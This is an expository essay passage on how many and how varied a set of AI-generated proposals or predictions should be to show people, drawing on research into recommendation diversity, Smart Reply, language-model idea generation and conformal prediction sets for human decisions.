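Even when people are exploring, they may read only a small part of what they get. The writers in the Luminate study made an average of 4.3 requests, which would have produced about 170 responses, and explored about 14 of them, or roughly three per request. They used titles and summaries to choose which ones to explore, so the others may still have helped by showing what else was possible. But several writers found 40 responses overwhelming, and Suh and colleagues report that the writers' suggestions included starting with one to three and making it easy to get more.

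## The case for showing a few that differ

The writers who tried Luminate explored about three of the forty responses to each request. A system could pick three and show only those. Supporters argue that a few well-chosen proposals can cover most of the useful differences among forty and take much less time to read. But the system has to choose the three together, because a proposal's usefulness depends on what else is in the set.

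### Judging the set as a whole

*Summarization*, by Goldstein and Carbonell, describes a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters. The top result is about the crash of TWA flight 800 near Long Island, and so are the next 32. Each article matches the search well, but the reporter may give up before finding a second disaster.

A system that scores each candidate separately and shows the highest scorers will often show several near-copies of one proposal, because near-copies of the top candidate usually score almost as high. For example, if most people who ask for a function to find duplicate customers want exact matching, the ten highest-scoring functions may all use exact matching.

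Designers of recommendation systems have long treated this as a conflict between accuracy and variety, and added some variety by hand. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that much of the conflict comes from how designers measure accuracy. The usual measures add up the value of everything on the list, but a person choosing a film for the evening will watch only one.

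In their model, items come in types, and the user wants exactly one type. The system knows how likely each type is but not which one the user wants today. Items of the wrong type are worth nothing. Items of the right type vary in value, and the system can't tell which are best. The user looks at the whole list and uses the best item on it. With two types, the expected value of the list is

*p*₁ × *h*(*a*₁) + *p*₂ × *h*(*a*₂)

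where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that the user wants each type, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the numbers of each type shown, and *h*(*a*) is the expected value of the best of *a* items. Each extra item of a type raises *h* by less than the one before. A third romance film may well be better than the first two, but a twentieth is unlikely to beat the other nineteen.

Peng and colleagues take an example from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix. A user watches romance films 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. Suppose the list has ten slots and the films' values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most films are worth less than 1 and a few are worth much more. Then *h*(*a*) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*a*. The first romance film adds 0.7 to the value of the list, the second adds 0.35 and the third adds 0.23. The first action film adds 0.3, so it goes in before the third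 romance film. Filling every slot this way gives seven romance films and three action films.

| Films shown | Expected value of the best film | Expected total value of all films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten romance | 2.05 | 7.0 |
| Seven romance, three action | 2.37 | 5.8 |
| Five romance, five action | 2.28 | 5.0 |
| Three romance | 1.28 | 2.1 |
| Two romance, one action | 1.35 | 1.7 |

A measure that adds up the value of every film ranks a list of ten romance films above a mixed list. For someone who will watch only one film, the mixed list is about 15% better. The model doesn't assume that the user likes variety, so this advantage comes entirely from uncertainty about what they want tonight.

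In the same table, three mixed films are worth 1.35, much less than ten romance films at 2.05. The model assumes that looking at films takes no time or effort and that the user always recognises the best one, so adding films never makes a list worse. Showing just a few proposals therefore makes sense only if reading them takes time or effort, or if it is hard to tell which one is best.

The effort of looking at each option can be enough to justify showing a few that differ. If looking at each film subtracts more than about 0.1, on a scale where an average film of the right type is worth 1, the three mixed films beat the ten romance films. If it subtracts between 0.23 and 0.3, two romance films and one action film make the best list of any length.

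### When variety helps less

Variety adds little to a very short list. In the example, replacing the third romance film with an action film raises the value only from 1.28 to 1.35. Peng and colleagues also find that when one type is much more popular than the other, the best short lists contain mostly that type. Suppose a user wants a comedy 90% of the time and an action film otherwise, and any film of the right type has a 40% chance of satisfying them. The first five slots should go to comedies and the sixth to an action film, so a system with room for three proposals should show three comedies.

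The right amount of variety also depends on how much better the best items are than the rest. Peng and colleagues work out the best mix for several distributions of value as the list grows very long. For Steck's user, their formulas give these shares:

| How values vary among films of the right type | Romance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Each film satisfies the user or doesn't, with equal chances for all films | 50% | 50% |
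| Evenly spread between a minimum and a maximum | 60% | 40% |
| Exponential | 70% | 30% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 2) | 84% | 16% |
| Very heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 1.5) | 93% | 7% |

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few items are worth far more than all the others. Even after eight romance films, a ninth might be a masterpiece, so it makes sense to keep adding the likelier type. With ten slots and α = 2, the best list has nine romance films and one action film, and is about 10% better than ten romance films. Ideas for a new company may well be like this, because one can be worth more than hundreds of others. But a small bug fix usually either works or doesn't, so after one or two attempts based on the likeliest diagnosis, it is better to use the next slot for a different diagnosis.

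Another of their results is that it can be best to include more options of the types on which people have more specific tastes. Grocers give ice cream more space than milk, although more shoppers buy milk. Suppose any given milk satisfies 90% of the people who want milk, and any given ice cream satisfies 20% of those who want ice cream. To maximise the chance of satisfying each shopper, a very large shop would stock about ten ice creams for every milk. Similarly, a tool that suggests email replies may need only one way to say "yes" but several ways to decline, since people are probably fussier about how they turn someone down.

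The model is deliberately simple. Real films can be both romantic and funny, and people sometimes want either of two types. Most of the results also describe very long lists, while the systems in this debate may show three proposals. The model is most useful for explaining why individually good proposals can make a poor set, and less useful as a guide to exact proportions.

### Three different proposals against ten similar ones

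People don't always recognise the best proposal, and a simple calculation shows how this affects the choice between a few varied proposals and many similar ones. Suppose the values of proposals to a person follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and any two proposals in the set have values with correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, whether one proposal suits the person has no bearing on whether the next one does. If *r* is close to 1, the proposals suit the person equally well or equally badly, so they are redundant. The person judges each proposal with a random error of standard deviation *τ* and picks the one that looks best. Compared with picking at random, they gain on average

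*c*(*k*) × (1 − *r*) / √((1 − *r*) + *τ*²)

where *c*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

The formula follows from separating what the proposals share from what distinguishes them. If a developer wants near-matches merged, ten exact-match functions all fall short by about the same amount, and choosing carefully among them doesn't help. The person can choose only on the remaining variation, which has variance 1 − *r*. Their own errors add *τ*², so the differences they perceive have variance (1 − *r*) + *τ*². The best-looking proposal appears to beat the average by *c*(*k*) times the square root of that variance. Only the fraction (1 − *r*) / ((1 − *r*) + *τ*²) of this apparent lead is real, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the apparent lead by this fraction gives the formula.

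When *τ* is 1, the errors are as large as the variation in value, and the person picks the better of two independent proposals 75% of the time. If the two proposals have a correlation of 0.8, that falls to 63%, because their values tend to be closer.

| Set | Gain when *τ* = 1 | Gain with perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent proposals (*r* = 0) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Three similar proposals (*r* = 0.8) | 0.15 | 0.38 |
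| Ten similar proposals (*r* = 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| A thousand similar proposals (*r* = 0.8) | 0.59 | 1.45 |
| Ten independent proposals (*r* = 0) | 1.09 | 1.54 |

Showing three independent proposals improves the result more than twice as much as showing ten similar ones. Matching that improvement would take over 1,000 similar proposals, and the person would have to judge the last as carefully as the first. This is probably the best argument for showing a few different proposals. Adding near-copies improves the result very slowly, and errors in judgement slow the improvement further.

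However, ten independent proposals gain 1.09, so the calculation supports showing varied proposals but not limiting them to a few. Going from three proposals to ten adds 0.49, or 0.07 per extra proposal. Showing three is better only if the effort of reading each extra one outweighs that gain, or if people judge less carefully when they have more to read, and the formula leaves out both effects.

The result also depends on how correlated the ten proposals are. If their correlation is below about 0.53, they beat the three independent proposals even with *τ* at 1. The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. The real figure will vary by task and can't be inferred from how similar the texts are.

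The three proposals may also be worse on average, because a system that selects for variety has to pass over some of its best candidates. If this lowers average quality by more than 0.32 standard deviations, the three are no longer better than the ten similar ones. Showing only one proposal can also be better than showing three. If the system ranks candidates well enough that its top one is 0.60 standard deviations above average, a person who sees only that candidate already does as well as one who chooses among the three.

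### Choosing a varied set

Goldstein and Carbonell's answer to the reporter's problem is a rule called maximal marginal relevance. It builds the list one item at a time. The first item is simply the best match for the request. After that, each remaining candidate gets the score

*λ* × (match with the request) − (1 − *λ*) × (similarity to the closest item already chosen)

and the candidate with the highest score goes next. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much variety the list has. At 1, the rule gives an ordinary ranking. At 0, it ignores the request after the first choice and looks only for difference, much as the lighting program of Marks and colleagues filled its gallery.

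Here is how the rule would choose three duplicate-customer functions with *λ* at 0.5. The scores for match and the similarities are invented. The similarity is 0.96 between the two exact-match versions, 0.4 between exact matching and same-email matching, 0.3 between exact matching and near-matching, and 0.5 between same-email matching and near-matching.

| Candidate | Match with the request | Score for second place | Score for third place |
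|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, version A | 0.90 | chosen first | |
| Exact match, version B | 0.88 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Same email address | 0.70 | 0.15 | chosen second |
| Near-match | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The near-match version takes third place even though version B matches the request much better. With *λ* at 0.9, version B would take second place.

Goldstein and Carbonell tried the rule on a search for news about Brazil's foreign debt. The collection contained two copies of one article, which came eighth and ninth in the ordinary ranking. With *λ* at 0.7, the second copy dropped to nineteenth out of twenty. They suggest starting a search with *λ* at about 0.3 to get an idea of what is there, then rewording the request and raising *λ* to about 0.7. In a pilot study with five students, three saw a use for both a varied list and an ordinary one. One student planned to find a topic with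 the varied list, then switch to the ordinary one for more on it.

The rule compares each candidate only with its closest match in the list, whereas a determinantal point process takes all the similarities into account at once. It assigns each possible set a probability, which is higher for sets of good and varied items. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, picture each item as an arrow. Better items have longer arrows, and similar items have arrows that point in similar directions. Two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram, and three form the edges of a slanted box. The probability of a set is proportional to the square of this area or volume, which is large only when the arrows are long and point in different directions.

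For two items with qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂ and similarity *s*, the squared area is

*q*₁² × *q*₂² × (1 − *s*²)

With the match scores above as qualities, exact-match version A and the same-email version are nearly seven times as likely to appear together as the two exact-match versions. A third item adds no volume if its arrow lies between the other two in the same plane, even if it isn't very close to either. An example might be a compromise between two functions already in the set.

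Finding the single most probable set is too slow when there are many candidates, so programs usually add one item at a time, choosing whichever increases the volume most. Kulesza and Taskar used a version of this method to choose sentences for news summaries. *TWIST* (2026) uses the same mathematics to get varied pictures from fast image generators.

A large test in France shows how large the drawbacks of this kind of variety can be. The pass Culture is a government app that gives young people money to spend on books, films, concerts and other cultural activities. Most of the money was going on books and cinema, so Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues tried to make the app's recommendations more varied (*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, 2025). For ten days, about 400,000 users got one of three lists of up to 60 items. One list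 came from the existing system. For the other two, a determinantal point process picked 60 items from the system's top 1,000, in one case weighting them by how well they suited the user.

| List | Click rate | Novelty to the user (maximum 6.5) | Volume, compared with the existing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.54% | 3.13 | 1 |
| Varied, weighted by fit | 0.34% | 3.51 | 12 |
| Varied, unweighted | 0.29% | 3.59 | 15.8 |

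The click rate fell by 37% with the weighted list and by 46% with the unweighted one, but the recommendations scored 12% to 15% higher for novelty, a measure that gives points for categories and venues the user hasn't tried. The twelvefold increase in volume is misleading for 60 items, because stretching a shape by about 4% in each of 60 directions multiplies its volume by twelve.

The drop in clicks is a reason to watch average quality. Ibrahim and colleagues drew their items at random from a pool of 1,000, with only a mild preference for better ones, so the lists included many items that didn't suit the user. They plan to give quality more weight. A system with a public purpose might accept fewer clicks if some young people discovered the theatre, though a ten-day test of clicks can't show whether anyone did.

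All these methods depend on how the designer measures similarity. Ibrahim and colleagues compared titles and descriptions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For code, a better test would be to run each function on the same customer list and compare which records each one removes.

### Smart Reply's rules

Google's Smart Reply, which put three short answers under an email, was an early product built around a small, varied set of suggestions. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) describe a first model that selected about 11% of messages for suggestions, and a second that then scored replies from an approved list by how likely the person was to send them.

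The highest-scoring replies were often the same answer in different words. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the top ten were ways of saying yes, and the other was "What time?". Lowering the scores of very general replies removed the plain "Yes!", but the new top ten were all ways of saying yes.

Google therefore grouped the approved replies by intent, meaning what the sender wants to get across, such as thanking someone or declining an invitation. The engineers began with about 100 intents and a few example replies for each. A program spread these labels to similar replies and found new groups, and people checked the results. Two rules then picked the three suggestions:

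- Go down the ranked list and skip any reply whose intent is already among the suggestions.
- If at least one of the top two replies is positive and none of the top three is negative, search again among negative replies only and put the best one in third place.

If all the replies were negative, a similar rule added a positive one. For the meeting, the final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The first two seem to mean the same thing. The rule against duplicates can only catch replies grouped under the same intent, so the grouping must have put these two under different ones.

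The second rule makes sense in Peng and colleagues' model. Suppose 80% of people want to accept an invitation and 20% want to decline, and each suggestion's wording suits 70% of the people who want to give that answer. A third way to say yes helps only the people who want to accept, dislike the first two suggestions, and like the third, who are about 5% of the total, while a first way to say no helps 14%. The negative reply is the better use of the last slot unless fewer than about 8% of people want to decline.

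But Google applied the rule no matter how unlikely a negative answer was. Kannan and colleagues thought people should have "a real choice", and suspected that the model underrated refusals because people often word them indirectly. The argument is about control as well as convenience, because three ways to say yes make it easier to accept than to decline. The rule gave people who wanted to decline a one-tap answer too.

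When Google turned off Smart Reply's variety rules and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click rate fell by about 7.5%. Kannan and colleagues also report that 20% of the suggestions people used came from third place, which usually held the reply added for variety. This is weaker evidence, because people would presumably have used some third-place replies anyway. The gain from variety was modest, but in the pass Culture test variety lowered clicks. Smart Reply kept its best answer and replaced only near-copies or the third reply, while the French system gave up much of its ranking.

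*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a faster way to score replies, but the system still typically showed three, left out duplicates and made sure that one was negative if the other two were positive. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2019) proposes a model meant to learn the possible intents from data instead of relying on rules. Each message in an email archive has only one reply, so the data don't include the other things the person might have said. The model therefore treats the intent as a hidden variable, which can be changed to produce different replies to the same message.

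### Getting candidates that differ

Google's engineers could pick from a long list of approved replies, but a system that writes its own proposals can choose a varied set only if its candidates differ. Language models tend to repeat themselves when they answer the same request many times, and several methods are meant to prevent this.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared many of these methods on one task, inventing products for college students that would sell for less than $50. They scored the diversity of each set of 100 ideas as 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of ideas. Students' own ideas scored 0.773. Most of the other sets below came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

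| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o planning its ideas in steps | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
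| GPT-4o making each idea "bolder", twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o in a separate session for each idea | 0.452 |

Pooling the four models gave nearly as much variety as the students did. But the most varied model scored 0.756 by itself, so pooling barely improved on it. The least varied scored 0.682, which suggests that pooling helps mainly because nobody has to know in advance which model is the most varied. This gives some support to coding tools that give one task to models from several companies, although results about product ideas may not apply well to code.

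Personas and design constraints worked well too. A persona is a short description of a person, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, and a constraint might require the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope. Both give the model a different problem each time. The sonnets added randomness but had little to do with the task, and helped much less.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, increased diversity moderately, from 0.618 at a temperature of 0 to 0.679 at 1, the setting used for the plain request in the table. Above 1, the output was often nonsense.

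Two methods reduced variety. Asking the model to make its ideas bolder led many of them to converge on the same features, especially scents. Using separate sessions produced the least variety, probably because the model couldn't see its earlier ideas and so repeated the ones it was most likely to produce. Superset's guide suggests both running the same coding agent several times on one task and steering each run toward a different approach. On this evidence, steering should produce much more variety.

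Personas don't always help, either. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which GPT-4 generated business ideas for reducing waste. Random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons, and in one the average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560. In the product task, very eccentric personas, including Martians, made the ideas less like the students' ideas, but they still formed clusters.

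Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, therefore chose the personas as a set. They tried picking personas that together represent as much of a population as possible, and also picking personas that are as far apart as possible. They also had a model evolve new personas unlike any in the original collection. They then gave the chosen personas to a language model and asked it for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tin can.

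| Prompt | Variety | Originality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.42 | 10.8 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 11.9 | 4.28 |
| Evolved personas, far apart | 2.53 | 13.6 | 4.08 |
| Evolved personas plus a prompt written to encourage creativity | 6.11 | 17.7 | 3.38 |

Random personas increased variety by about 9%, and the evolved ones by about 79%, for a 5% loss of usefulness. The creative prompt had a much larger effect, scoring about 5.2 for variety even without the personas, but its ideas were clearly less useful. Whether either loss is worth it depends on how much usefulness varies from idea to idea, as in the calculation with the limit of 0.32. Automated measures and language models did the scoring, so the numbers don't show whether people would find the ideas useful or notice the differences between them.

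Moon and colleagues also found that personas chosen to be far apart always led to more varied answers than personas chosen to represent the population. The two aims can conflict when a person sees only three proposals. In Steck's example, the best list reflects how often the user wants each type of film, while a set chosen for maximum difference may be filled with things almost nobody wants. There is some sign of this in the product ideas too. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the further a student's idea was from anything the model had produced, the less willing customers were to buy it.

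A system can reduce this problem by generating more candidates than it shows. For the duplicate-customer function, it could give several runs different instructions about what counts as a duplicate and what to do with one. It could then discard the functions that fail basic tests, keep only one of any that remove the same records, and use maximal marginal relevance to pick three of the rest. The developer would read three functions that pass the tests and each treat "J. Smith" differently. But if none of the instructions mentioned flagging duplicates for a human to check, no selection method could add that option.

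## The case for letting the system's uncertainty set the number

Some requests have an obvious answer and others don't, so the right number of proposals may differ from one request to the next. People who hold the fourth view therefore want the system to show one proposal when its uncertainty is low and several when it is high, instead of a fixed number.

Suppose half of a system's cases are easy and half are hard. In the easy cases, its first answer is right 96% of the time and its second 2%. In the hard ones, its first three answers are right 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the system always shows two answers, the right one is among them 84% of the time. If it shows one answer in the easy cases and three in the hard ones, people still read two on average, but the right answer is among those shown 93% of the time.

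### How conformal prediction works

Designers usually build such sets with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They choose the coverage, and the number of answers follows from it. The method needs a model that gives each possible answer a probability, and a batch of past cases, with known right answers, that the model did not train on.

Take a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photos. The designer wants 90% coverage and has 99 past cases.

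1. Score the past cases. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. Choose a threshold. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new photo, include every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

Here are two new photos, with made-up probabilities:

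| Diagnosis | Sure case | Unsure case |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 92% | 41% |
| Psoriasis | 5% | 30% |
| Ringworm | 2% | 18% |
| Melanoma | 1% | 11% |
| Set shown | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm |

With *n* past cases and an allowed error rate *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th score.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. So there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, which puts the right diagnosis in the set. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. If the model is overconfident, it will have given some right diagnoses very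 low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. But the guarantee can fail if the clinic starts to see different kinds of patients.

Only one diagnosis can be right, so each one adds its own probability to the coverage, and a 15% cutoff works like the earlier threshold *c*/*s* for suggestions worth reading. In conformal prediction, however, the cutoff depends on the coverage the designer asked for, not on reading time. A designer who asks for 99% coverage may get sets too long to be worth reading.

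### Sets of varying size against sets of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people choose better when the size of the set varies. It used three tasks: naming an object after seeing it for 0.22 seconds, labelling the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. People who saw a set could still choose an answer outside it. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set and told people that coverage, but did not show which answer the model ranked highest.

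| Task | Coverage, three answers | Coverage, conformal | Average size, conformal | Effect on accuracy | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

The effect is the difference in average accuracy between the two kinds of set, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. With effects of 0.4 to 0.7, a random person with conformal sets would score higher than a random person with three answers roughly 61% to 69% of the time. All three differences were statistically significant. People with conformal sets were clearly faster only on the names task.

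The conformal sets were also smaller on average, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of varying the size from that of having less to read. People gained most when the set held a single answer. In a follow-up on the emotions task, Cresswell and colleagues used a less refined procedure that produced larger sets, averaging 2.77 answers. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference that could be chance. For sets of the same size, people did about equally well under both procedures, but the less refined one produced fewer single answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing one answer when the model's uncertainty is low.

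A better model helped for the same reason. On the objects task, Cresswell and colleagues compared the model in the table with a weaker one that was right 61% of the time. The better model improved accuracy much more for people who saw conformal sets than for people who always saw three answers, because more of the conformal sets contained only one answer, while the other group still had to choose among three.

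On two of the three tasks, emotions and names, people would have been right more often if they had accepted the model's first answer. On the emotions task, the set contained the right answer 92% of the time, but people chose correctly only 59% of the time, while the model's first answer was right 67% of the time. People did better than the model only at naming objects, and they did so even without its help. Showing several answers makes sense when the person knows something the model doesn't, and on the emotions and names tasks people apparently didn't know enough.

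### Making people choose from the set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) examines whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the set. In the study, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers, sorting distorted photos into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. People using the strict version had to choose from the set, while those using the lenient version could also click "Other" and pick any category.

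People did better in the strict version at every coverage level where the system was competitive. Without help, they were right 76% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 85% of the time.

If the set contains the right answer 95% of the time, a person who must choose from it has to pick the right answer in 80% of the cases where it appears just to match unaided people, and in 89% to match the classifier. They will always choose correctly when the set contains only the right answer.

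Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts from the lenient version. People gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one more often than they found the right answer when the set lacked it. This only partly explains the result, because the wrong answers seem to include picks from inside the set, which the strict version wouldn't have prevented. Still, people who are free to answer from outside the set need to know when to do so, and many of these people apparently didn't.

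The designer also has to find the best coverage. With 120 past cases there are 120 thresholds to compare, and testing each one on real people takes many answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the number by assuming that anyone who finds the right answer in a large set would also find it in a smaller set that still contains it, and that anyone who misses it in the smaller set would also miss it in the larger one. They start with the middle threshold, and each person's answer then settles the result for at least half of the remaining thresholds. About seven answers can therefore replace 120.

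Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, since the same person can't see the same photo for the first time twice. On average, it held. People were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right answer, except on easy photos. But this was one task with everyday photos, and the participants were online workers, not specialists.

### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to decisions such as moves in a long game, which, unlike photo labels, may have no single right answer. An AI agent scores every possible action, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The person may then take any action that scores within *ε* of the best one. The system doesn't aim for a chosen coverage.

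The number *ε* sets how much freedom the person has, from little but the AI's top-scoring action at 0 to any action at 1. Suppose *ε* is 0.1. If the scores are 1.00, 0.95, 0.93, 0.60 and 0, the person gets three options. If they are 1.00, 0.70, 0.40 and 0, the person gets one. The number of options depends on how close the other scores are to the top one, even though *ε* stays the same.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the system with a game played on a map of 100 forest tiles. Each turn, the player chooses one burning tile to put out. Every other burning tile may set fire to its neighbours, and burns out after three turns. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The AI had trained on 150,000 games. The system faded out the burning tiles that the player wasn't allowed to choose.

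The study had 1,600 participants, who each played ten games after a short tutorial. The researchers varied *ε* from 0 to 1 and collected 400 games at each value. Players did best at an *ε* of about 0.1, where their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing without help and 2.31% higher than that of the AI playing alone.

The reward falls by one for each tile that catches fire, so by these figures, people using the system lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than unaided players and 2% fewer than the AI. Most of the improvement over unaided players came from the AI, which would have lost about 28% fewer tiles than they did. The extra 2% was statistically significant but may be slightly too high, since the researchers seem to have chosen the best *ε* from the same games they used to measure the gain.

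Still, people who played worse than the AI did better than it when they used the system. This is probably because the system removed the moves the AI rated as clearly bad and let people choose among those it rated almost equally, where its ranking was least reliable. Straitouri and colleagues don't establish this, and say the factors behind the gain need more study. If the AI were better, people might not be able to improve on it.

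To find the best *ε* without testing every value equally, Straitouri and colleagues designed a search that gradually narrows the range:

- Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and have people play several games at the midpoint of each.
- Drop any interval whose average reward is too far below the best one.
- Split the remaining intervals in half and test their midpoints with more games each.
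- Repeat until the games run out, then keep the best midpoint.

This works only if a small change in *ε* makes a small difference to the average reward. Otherwise, a poor result at the midpoint would tell us nothing about nearby values. The system keeps the difference small by adding a small random boost to every score except the best, so that an action near the cutoff is only sometimes in the set. Without the boost, a tiny change in *ε* could add an action to the set in every similar position.

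In tests using the recorded games, the search came closer to the best value than a method that divided the same number of games evenly among 100 values. But one example run used 30,000 games, almost twice as many as the 1,600 participants played in total. Running that many is feasible for a short online game, but a hospital couldn't try out thousands of treatment decisions to work out how much freedom to give its doctors.

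### What the guarantee leaves out

Hullman and colleagues point out that a 90% guarantee applies only to the average over many cases, though doctors might read it as the chance that the set in front of them contains the right diagnosis. If 80% of patients are easy to diagnose and their sets contain the right diagnosis 98% of the time, coverage for the other 20% can be as low as 58% while the average stays at 90%. The sets may therefore be least reliable for the patients whose diagnosis is most in doubt. A designer can demand 90% coverage for each of several groups of patients, but this takes more data. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual without assumptions about how the data arise.

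Another problem is that the set in the unsure case above doesn't show that eczema is more than twice as likely as ringworm. It also leaves out melanoma, which had an 11% chance. Missing a melanoma can be far worse than ordering an unnecessary test, but the threshold treats all errors as equally bad. A doctor who saw the probabilities might well test for melanoma. Hullman and colleagues would prefer accurate probabilities where they are available, because a person can weigh them against how bad each mistake would be. But accurate probabilities for many possible answers require far more data, so designers use prediction sets instead.

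Hullman and colleagues also describe several ways people use a set. Some decide on an answer first and check whether the set contains it. Others consider only the answers in the set, perhaps treating them as equally likely. A cautious person might choose the treatment whose worst outcome, across the diagnoses shown, is least bad. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky. People using these different approaches can make different decisions from the same set, and the coverage guarantee doesn't show which approach is best.

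Two theoretical papers try to connect prediction sets to decisions. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best decision rule and the best sets for someone who knows only the coverage and wants to limit the worst-case expected loss. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers cases where the outcome depends on the action, as when each treatment has its own set of likely results, and examines what guarantee would justify choosing the treatment with the best worst case. Focusing on the worst case suits cautious decision makers, but someone choosing a film or an email reply probably cares more about the likely result.

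Prediction sets can also conflict with the usual reason for keeping a person involved, which is that the person may know something the model doesn't. A doctor may have learned something from talking to the patient that isn't in the photo. The model's probabilities don't reflect this information, so the set may exclude a diagnosis the doctor has good reason to suspect. Hullman and colleagues note that if the doctor knows nothing extra, letting the model decide would usually give better results.

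### When the right answer is missing

A doctor who has to choose from the set can't act on that suspicion. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. In its experiments with the same kind of distorted photos, any narrowing of the choices caused some harm. Showing all 16 categories caused none, but that gives no help.

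One proposed method for limiting the harm uses past cases in which people answered without help. The designer counts the cases in which the person was right but the set would have left out their answer, and makes the sets larger if the count is too high. With 99 past cases and a limit of 5%, the sets may leave out a person's right answer in at most four cases. The method also assumes that a smaller set that still contains the right answer would not cause anyone to answer wrongly. Under a weaker assumption, which researchers can test, the method gives only a range for the harm, and the range is often wide.

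Limiting harm can lower accuracy. A 1% limit ruled out the settings with the highest average accuracy, because they harmed people in more than 1% of cases. A hospital might accept those settings if they corrected many more mistakes than they caused, but the patients who benefit and the patients who lose out are different people. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study of a Google tool that offers sets of possible skin conditions, in which doctors and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. That figure doesn't show how often the tool led them away from a diagnosis they would have got right.

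Showing the most likely answers doesn't always give the best accuracy either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When A is right, the person can't tell it from the others and guesses. When B or C is right, they sometimes choose A by mistake but never confuse B with C.

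| Set shown | How often the person is right |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A and B | 41% |
| A, B and C | 49% |
| B and C | 60% |

The best set leaves out A, the most likely answer, because without A the person always recognises B or C when one of them is right. Conformal prediction could never produce this set, since any threshold that admits B also admits A. The system has to choose the answers together, as it must when choosing a few varied proposals.

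De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every problem with many possible answers. They offer a faster method that builds a set by repeatedly adding the answer that most improves the person's estimated accuracy. By that estimate, it never does worse than the usual threshold rules, and it did better in simulations. But it needs data on which answers people confuse, and its design allows it to leave out an answer that is right 40% of the time.

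### Open-ended text

Most proposals in this debate are texts, pictures or programs, for which there may be no single right answer. A probability cutoff can also fail when a model divides the probability of one answer among many wordings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone wants to accept an invitation, and the model spreads that 80% evenly over forty ways of saying yes. Each wording has a 2% probability, so a 15% cutoff excludes them all, and a cutoff low enough to include one would include all forty.

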